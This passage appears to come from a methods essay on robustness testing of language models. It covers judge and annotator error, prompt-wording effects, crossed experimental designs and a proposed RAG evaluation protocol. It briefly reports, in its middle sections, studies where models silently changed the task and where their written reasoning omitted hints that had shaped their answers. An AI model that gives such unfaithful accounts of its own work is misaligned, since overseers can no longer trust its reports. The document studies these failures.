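Sun and colleagues tried several prompts for marking answers with GPT-4o and kept the one that agreed best with people. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was still 0.79 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human markers agreed with each other at 0.90, though 50 examples give only a rough estimate of the difference. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in most of their main tests to avoid this disagreement over marking.

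*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in tests with deliberately swapped reference answers. The judges often did not follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

In a robustness test, a factual-consistency metric can show a drop in performance that isn't real. A model passes when it follows a sensible document about toothache but fails when it follows an absurd one just as closely.

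The judge may also see the added text itself. Let p be the true share of good outputs, a the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The test then reports

reported pass rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that a is 95% and b is 10% before the tester adds a misleading paragraph. These made-up cases show two ways in which the paragraph could affect the judge:

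| | True share of good outputs | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paragraph | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| After, only the judge is misled | 80% | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| After, model and judge are both misled | 70% | 95% | 38% | 78% |

If the paragraph misleads only the judge, the score falls by 8 points even though the model did as well as before. If it misleads both the judge and the model, the judge accepts many of the model's new mistakes, and the score doesn't show a real drop of 10 points in the model's performance.

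It helps to give the judge only the request, the permitted source and the output, without revealing which outputs came from the perturbed input. The instructions should also state what the permitted source is. A faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) instead has the judge decide from the task whether the answer must be based on the context, and the judge could decide differently for the original and perturbed inputs.

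Hiding the added text would not have prevented the toothache error, because the absurd advice was in both the permitted source and the answer. Testers can check for such errors by having people mark a sample of answers from each condition.

### Labels that aren't what they seem

Researchers evaluate these metrics against human labels, which are also flawed. Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Most benchmarks collect one label per summary and assume that annotators applied this rule.

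In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested that assumption on four benchmarks. They had five open models mark each sentence as supported or not, then compared the human verdicts with the average and lowest marks in each summary. If people follow the strict rule, their verdicts should match the lowest mark better than the average.

On two benchmarks, human verdicts correlated more strongly with the average mark than with the lowest mark for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest mark. People seem to pass many summaries that are mostly right. However, the correlations are all fairly weak, so neither the average nor the lowest mark explains the verdicts very well.

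Mistakes by the models could also produce this pattern, because a single false alarm can reduce the lowest score to zero. A person therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and disagreed with the models on roughly 10% to 29% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers calculated that these disagreements were too few to explain the result.

In some summaries that people had passed, all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the passed summaries on one benchmark and 2% to 14% on the other three. A person reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 contained errors.

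The benchmark with the 40% figure comes from LLM-AggreFact, which researchers use to rank checkers. If a checker correctly rejects one of these summaries, the benchmark counts that as a mistake. When one checker scores a point or two above another, the gap may therefore be partly due to closer agreement with lenient human annotators. Zhang and colleagues call for more carefully structured annotation. Researchers could do this by asking annotators about each sentence or claim separately.

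An LLM judge's marks also depend on how the tester words its instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model write four paraphrases of each judge prompt, asked people to check that the meaning was the same, and compared the marks from all five versions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two markers:

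| What varied | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing, same prompt run five times | 0.89 |
| Prompt wording, judging whether evidence supports an answer | 0.69 |
| Prompt wording, judging whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Prompt wording, human markers | 0.80 |

Judging support from evidence was the most stable of the tasks tested, which is encouraging for factual-consistency metrics, but the comparison is rough because the rows come from different sets of examples. The choice of judge also made a large difference. On this task, Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4o only 0.55.

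Rewording the prompt could also change how models ranked. When judges marked four models' answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so models with similar scores could easily change places.

Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings and keeping a mark only if more than half of them agree. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.63. But when judges marked on a scale, there was no majority in 41% of cases, and some of the improvement may come from leaving those cases out.

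In a robustness test, the outputs the judges disagree on could be the ones the perturbation damaged, so discarding them could remove the effect. It seems safer to keep every output and report the drop in score under each wording.

### How much error hides a small effect

Marking errors reduce a measured effect even when they are equally common in both conditions. If a and b stay the same, subtracting one reported pass rate from the other gives

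reported drop = (a − b) × true drop

GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and 22.8% of unsupported ones. If an added email lowered the true share of supported claims from 90% to 85% and these rates stayed the same, the reported share would fall by about 3 points [(0.819 − 0.228) × 5] instead of 5.

A smaller effect needs a larger sample. With perfect marking, the tester would need about 330 claims in each condition for a drop of 5 points to equal the 95% margin of error. With this checker, the tester would need about 1,670. Both figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same summary usually aren't, so a real test would need more.

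A larger sample doesn't help if the error rates differ between the conditions. Suppose the email also changes the style of the summaries, and the checker finds the new style slightly easier or harder to match with the source. The true drop is 5 points in every row:

| Supported claims accepted with the email | Reported drop |
|---|---|
| 85.4% | 0 points |
| 81.9%, the same as without it | 3.0 points |
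| 78.4% | 5.9 points |

The checker can be wrong about a fifth of the time and still detect the drop, but a 3.5-point change in how often it accepts supported claims is enough to hide it. Its acceptance rate for unsupported claims would have to change by about 20 points to hide the drop, because only 15% of the claims are unsupported.

The strict rule for whole summaries is even more fragile. If a checker wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary passes 73% of the time if it has three sentences (0.9³) and 59% of the time if it has five (0.9⁵). If the email only makes the model write two more accurate sentences, the pass rate still falls by 14 points.

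People could label a sample of claims to find out whether the checker's error rates have changed. To detect a change of 3.5 points, they would need about 930 supported claims in each condition. If their labels were accurate, they could measure the 5-point drop directly with about 330 claims in each condition.

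## Experiments that separate distraction from re-interpretation

Even with perfect marking, a tester who counts the bridge summaries that mention bus detours cannot tell whether the school bus message changed how the model interpreted the request or only distracted it. To find out, the tester must run extra versions of the experiment.

### Stating the task in half of the runs

A crossed design varies two things together. The bus message is absent or present, and the request is either open ("Summarise this report") or explicit ("Summarise this report for a general reader"). The two models in the earlier example mentioned detours equally often, one through re-interpretation and the other through distraction. The explicit request gives different predictions for them:

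| Request | Bus message | Detours mentioned if the cause is re-interpretation | Detours mentioned if the cause is distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | absent | 18% | 18% |
| Open | present | 50% | 50% |
| General summary | absent | 10% | 10% |
| General summary | present | 10% | 46% |

When the request rules out the transport reading, the first model again mentions detours in 10% of its summaries, the normal rate for general summaries. The second model was already writing mostly general summaries, and about 46% of those still mention detours.

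Many real models will do some of both. To measure the mixture, the tester can add an explicit request for a transport summary. With the bus message present, let g be the share of explicitly general summaries that mention detours, t the share of explicitly transport-focused ones, and o the share with the open request. If r is the chance that the model takes the open request to be about transport, then o = r × t + (1 − r) × g, which gives

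r = (o − g) / (t − g)

If g is 33%, t is 90% and o is 50%, r is about 30%. Without the message it was 10%, so the message changed the reading in some runs and distracted the model in others. The formula needs a feature that differs clearly between the two kinds of summary, because otherwise it divides by a number close to zero.

It also assumes that a model writes the same kind of summary when the user states the task as when the model infers it. That may be false, because the explicit request is itself a change to the input. In Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), *Testing for LLM response differences*, the example is a question to Llama-3-8B about whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great. The model answered yes about 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% when it called him "R.A. Fisher". (In the caption to their figure, the second question also ends "Was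 he a great man?", so the dots may not explain the whole difference.)

Acharyya and colleagues suggest comparing a new question with several questions that mean the same as the original, and counting a difference only if even the closest of them is far enough away. For yes-or-no results, the measure is

T = min_j |p_j − p′|

where p′ is the share of yes answers to the new question and p_j the share for equivalent wording j. Whether a summary mentions detours is a yes-or-no result, so the tester could word the request for a general summary in five ways and apply the same test. More wordings make a real effect harder to detect, because one of them may come close to the new result by luck.

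The model may also fail to follow the explicit request. Suppose the bus message causes no distraction, but in 45% of runs the model ignores "for a general reader" and writes a transport summary. The share with detours is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1, or 46%, the same share we would expect from distraction. Reading the summaries can help distinguish the two causes, because ignoring the instruction produces summaries that are about transport throughout, while distraction produces general summaries with stray detours.

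Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, list three causes of wrong answers: the difficulty of the task, the way the prompt presents it, and failure to follow instructions. Accuracy alone can't separate them. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps each problem and its answer fixed and changes one feature of the presentation at a time. On problems that require following a chain of events, replacing one stated detail with one the models had to infer cut the average accuracy of five small open models from 91.3% to 54.4%.

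The experiments changed distractors and missing details separately, so the results don't show whether distractors do more harm when a task is underspecified. However, distractors that closely resembled the real problem lowered accuracy in arithmetic and analogies, but not in the chain problems, where names in the question showed which chain mattered. A clear pointer to the task may therefore prevent distraction as well as misreading.

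If so, a drop back to 10% would not prove re-interpretation, since the explicit request might have just made the model focus on the report. The tester can check this by adding something clearly irrelevant, such as a soup recipe. The recipe gives the model no reason to change the task, so if it makes summaries worse under the open request but not under the explicit one, the explicit request is protecting the model from distraction.

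The rewriting experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues comes close to a crossed design, but it replaced the conversation with the explicit request and never tested the two together. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 53.6 to 73.9 with rewritten requests but only to 54.7 with a plain summary of the conversation, which suggests that shortening the conversation was not enough. However, the rewriting model also had rules drawn from past failures, which may account for some of the difference. A fairer test would keep the whole conversation and add the explicit request at the end.

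### Changing a fact in the source

Some errors are wrong under any interpretation. If the report lists an eight-week closure, both a general summary and a transport summary should give that figure. The tester can change the figure to five weeks throughout the report, leave everything else alone, and ask for new summaries. The claim about the closure should change, and the other claims should vary no more than they do between repeated runs.

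Summarizing an edited report with and without an added user message can reveal distraction. Suppose the edited report says a closure lasts five weeks, but the message mentions "the eight-week closure", which was the original plan. If the summary says five weeks without the message and eight weeks with it, the message has made the summary wrong, whatever the user wanted. But if the summary written with the message omits the closure's length, there is no claim to check, and the omission could come from the model re-interpreting the request.

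Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used matched edits to study on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small model writes answers and a larger one guides it word by word. They took questions about scientific papers and edited the evidence in several ways. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Evidence in the paper | Required response | Before training | After training |
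|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original answer | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Paraphrased | original answer | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Changed to support another answer | new answer | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Deleted | decline | 22.0% | 14.4% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the improvement in the first row. But after training, the model more often kept its old answer when the evidence changed. This happened on 35.8% of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model. Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass. The trained model kept most of its accuracy gain when they inserted irrelevant paragraphs, so it had not just become more sensitive to any edit. Bypass rose most on questions where the model had most strongly favoured the original answer before training, from 29% to 49% in the top quarter, compared with 12% to 17% in the bottom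 quarter.

A test with one document per question can't show whether a model uses the document, because a model that has memorised an answer to each question can give identical outputs. If each question comes with two documents that support different answers, a model that always gives the memorised answer can be right for at most one of them.

The study's prompt told models to use only the supplied document, so keeping the old answer was an error. But answers can still be wrong when the bypass rate is low. Adding the altered papers to the training data cut the bypass rate from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on altered papers fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%.

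Poor edits can ruin the test. If the tester changes "eight weeks" in the text but not in a table, the report supports both answers. Xu and colleagues checked that each edited paper supported only its new answer, and people reviewed the test pairs before any model saw them. The main scores still depend on short answers. For longer responses, Xu and colleagues split the text into claims and had an evaluator judge each one without being told which model wrote it. The share of supported claims fell from 69.8% to 57.0% after training.

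A paraphrase control matters just as much with summaries. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, looked for missing facts by editing the source and measuring how much less probable a fixed summary became. If ℓ(S | X) is the average log-probability per token of summary S given source X, the measure is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where X′ is the source with one fact replaced. A summary that contains the fact should have a larger Δ than one that omits it. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With Falcon-7B, editing the right fact scored 0.779 and mismatched edits scored 0.533. After they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the score was only 0.610. Much of the apparent response to the fact was a response to its wording.

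This test keeps the summary fixed, so it doesn't show what the model would write from the edited source. To find that out, a tester has to generate new summaries from the original, edited and paraphrased reports.

### Asking people what the request could mean

Neither design shows whether a new reading of the request is reasonable. To check that, the tester can show people the request, the report and any added message, and ask them to list what the user might want, which facts each reading calls for, and which sources the answer may use. The tester withholds the summaries because reading one full of bus detours might make the transport reading seem more natural.

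One group should see the input without the bus message, and a second group should see it with the message. If only the second group lists a transport summary, the message is a good reason to change the task.

The tester then scores every summary under every reading. In the earlier example, adding the message lowered the summary's F1 on the list of general facts but raised it on the transport list, which fits a change of task. A summary that presents the user's complaint about late buses as one of the inspectors' findings is wrong under both readings.

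The longer the list of accepted readings, the more likely a bad summary is to pass under one of them by chance. If a bad summary has a 10% chance of passing under each of five readings, and these chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing under at least one. It therefore makes sense to keep only readings that several people listed independently, and to use the same list for outputs with and without the message.

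Models can do some of this work. *From Answers to Interpretations* includes a prompt for assigning a likelihood to each reading of a question, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes one for scoring an answer from 0 to 10 under a single specified reading. Scoring answers this way seems safer, because a model that also lists the reasonable readings may misread the question in the same way as the tested model, and the tester would then count that misreading as reasonable.

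Agreement between annotators also needs careful measurement. In *MARCH* (2025), five annotators checked 60 examples from a dataset of ambiguous questions. Their average agreement about ambiguity was 97.8%, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.589. Nearly all the labels were the same, so high agreement was likely even by chance. A pilot that mixes clear and unclear requests would better measure how well people can tell them apart.

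### Letting the model state its reading

It would take less work to have the model explain how it understood the request. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model gives pairs of interpretations and answers, and three people judge whether each interpretation fits its answer. The pairs help users choose the answer they meant, but a good fit doesn't show that the interpretation produced the answer. For example, the interpretation "a general summary" fits many summaries that mention a detour, including those in which the detour leaked in from the conversation.

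Models can also change the task without mentioning it. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes tests in which a model had to evaluate how well a response used an article to address a query, but part of the material was missing. Models often evaluated how well the response summarised the article instead, without pointing out the missing material. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning left out hints that had influenced their answers.

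A model may adopt a new meaning for a word without showing it in its output. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) instructs models to interpret one word as another, then measures which word they are likely to write next. According to the paper, this tests how models produce words, which limits what it can establish about how they interpret them.

The crossed design can test whether a model followed its stated reading of the task. Suppose that, with the bus message present, a model always describes its task as a general summary, yet half of its summaries mention detours. If explicitly requesting a general summary cuts that to 10% with the message still there, the model probably wasn't following its stated reading when it wrote the original summaries. The tester should collect these statements in separate runs, because writing "this is a general summary"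 first could influence the summary that follows.

A model could instead ask the user. In one experiment in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models follow a speaker's instructions for a structure and may ask a question before giving its coordinates. A sensible question shows that the model's output can reflect uncertainty about the task, and the user's reply settles what the task is. But the tester no longer sees what the model would have done without the reply. Extra exchanges can also do harm, as the clarifying questions did in the experiment about the price of four bags.

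### What existing tests settle

Existing robustness tests usually fix one part of the problem in advance. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fixes which source a RAG system should rely on. If a model can answer correctly without documents, it must still answer correctly whatever documents it gets. If it can't, it must use a correct document or decline.

This gives every test a required response, but it is only one possible policy. An assistant told to use only its documents would fail whenever it knew an answer and properly declined to give it from memory. The marker first looks for the reference answer in the output, then accepts other wording if the embedding similarity exceeds 0.9. That can work for short answers, but it can't identify a good explanation built from different facts. Zeng and colleagues call altered documents the consistent weak point, although two of their nine models,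 Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with real search results.

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address whether context should matter at all. Their system finds statements such as "I am a high school student" and uses a language model to decide whether removing them would change the information needed for an answer. It removes the irrelevant ones, then generates the answer. An optional last step adapts the style for the user and checks that the content has stayed the same.

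People agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions. The system's errors included keeping "I am a full-time worker" in front of a question about Americans' working hours and removing "woman" from a question about what a woman's short hair means. On TruthfulQA, the average deviation in Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy across 18 identities fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. That measure would not show a loss that affected every identity equally, but the system's accuracy was 80.5%, close to the 80.3% scored with no identity in the prompt.

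This approach suits personal details that clearly don't affect the answer. It handles only explicit statements of identity, and its tests use reference answers or count refusals. For the bus message, the relevance check would have to determine whether the user wants a transport summary, which is what's in dispute.

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) avoid most disputes about acceptable answers by keeping the answers short. They build questions from Wikipedia sentences and the pages those sentences cite, then use a language model to check that each question has only one answer. Reviewers approved 189 of 200 sampled questions. Of the other 11, ten were badly formed and one had an invalid answer.

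Do and colleagues count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, which makes the effect of bad retrieval easier to interpret. When the search missed some of the needed pages, GPT-5's refusals rose from 1.8% to 26.5%, while its wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%. They conclude that the drop in correct answers isn't due to more hallucination. That fits GPT-5 fairly well, but GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 35.3%. The comparison is also between different questions, and those for which the search failed may be harder. Testing matched documents for the same question would remove that doubt. The paper rules out using the benchmark for long answers.

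### A small protocol for a RAG assistant

One possible test uses an assistant that answers from a staff handbook. An employee mentions that their team will be short-staffed in spring, and later asks, "What should I know about parental leave?" The employee may want to know what they are entitled to, or how to plan cover for their absence.

1. **Requests.** Choose 120 requests that need at least a paragraph in reply. Save the passages that the search step finds for each one and use them in every run, so that an added message can't change the search results. Write a related message and an irrelevant message of the same length for each request.
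2. **Readings.** Show each request and its passages to six people, three with the related message and three without it. They list possible readings, the facts that each requires, and the permitted sources. Keep a reading if at least two people in a group list it. Turn the most common reading in the group without the message into an explicit request that names the permitted source, and word it in five ways.
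3. **Runs.** Generate ten answers to each open request and ten to each explicit one, with no message, the related message and the irrelevant message. Use each explicit wording twice. Then repeat the open request without a message another ten times as a baseline. That makes 8,400 answers.
4. **Scores.** Measure claim support against the permitted source, and coverage of the facts for each reading. Hide the added messages from the checker unless they are a permitted source. Count refusals separately.
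5. **Blind review.** For each request, take one open and one explicit answer, each with and without the related message. Two new people review each of these 480 answers. They see the permitted source, the list of readings and the answer, but not the condition. They mark unsupported claims and choose the reading that the answer serves best.

At three minutes per judgement, the people in steps 2 and 5 would need about 84 hours. Their marks also show whether the automatic checker makes more mistakes in one condition than in another.

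The tester should average the ten answers to each request before comparing conditions, because they are not ten independent tests. Suppose the scores vary as much as a yes-or-no result that occurs 30% of the time, and the true effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 120 requests, the 95% margin of error for a change is then about 5 points. Ten answers are far too few to judge a single request. If its rates under two conditions were 10% and 46%, the margin of error would be 36 points, as large as the difference itself, and 50 answers per condition would reduce it to 16.

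For the rule below, a loss is a fall of at least 10 points in claim support or in coverage of the explicit reading's facts, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. The data rule out a loss if the intervals for both measures lie entirely within 10 points of zero. The two baseline batches must pass that second test before the tester labels anything. If the related message then causes a loss with open requests, the labels are:

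- **Distraction**, if the loss remains with explicit requests, reviewers match at least 90% of those answers to the requested reading, and the message causes no clear shift to another reading with open requests.
- **Re-interpretation**, if the data rule out a loss with explicit requests and reviewers match clearly more open answers to another reading when the message is present. The explicit wording must not also remove a loss caused by the irrelevant message, since that would suggest that it protects against distraction.
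- **Undecided**, in every other case, including a mixture of the two.

Here is how the rule would apply to three made-up assistants. Claim support stays the same in all of them, and the irrelevant message does no harm:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coverage, open requests | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| Loss of coverage, explicit requests | 1 (−4 to 6) | 16 (11 to 21) | 7 (2 to 12) |
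| Open answers that serve another reading, without and with the message | 8%, 35% | 8%, 10% | 8%, 22% |
| Explicit answers that serve the requested reading | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Label | re-interpretation | distraction | undecided |

The label for Assistant A depends heavily on the reviewers. If an irrelevant message does no harm, it can't show whether the explicit wording protects against distraction. A related message is more likely to distract.

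Re-interpretation may still be a mistake. The tester should check whether the people who saw the related message in step 2 also listed the new reading. If they did, the 18-point loss may come from measuring a good answer against the wrong list of facts. If nobody did, the assistant misread the request.

A sensible next step for Assistant C would be a matched edit. The tester could change the length of leave in the handbook passages from sixteen weeks to fourteen, and put sixteen weeks in the related message. If the assistant then answers fourteen weeks without the message and sixteen with it, that would show that the message can distract it, but not how much of the 18-point loss distraction explains.
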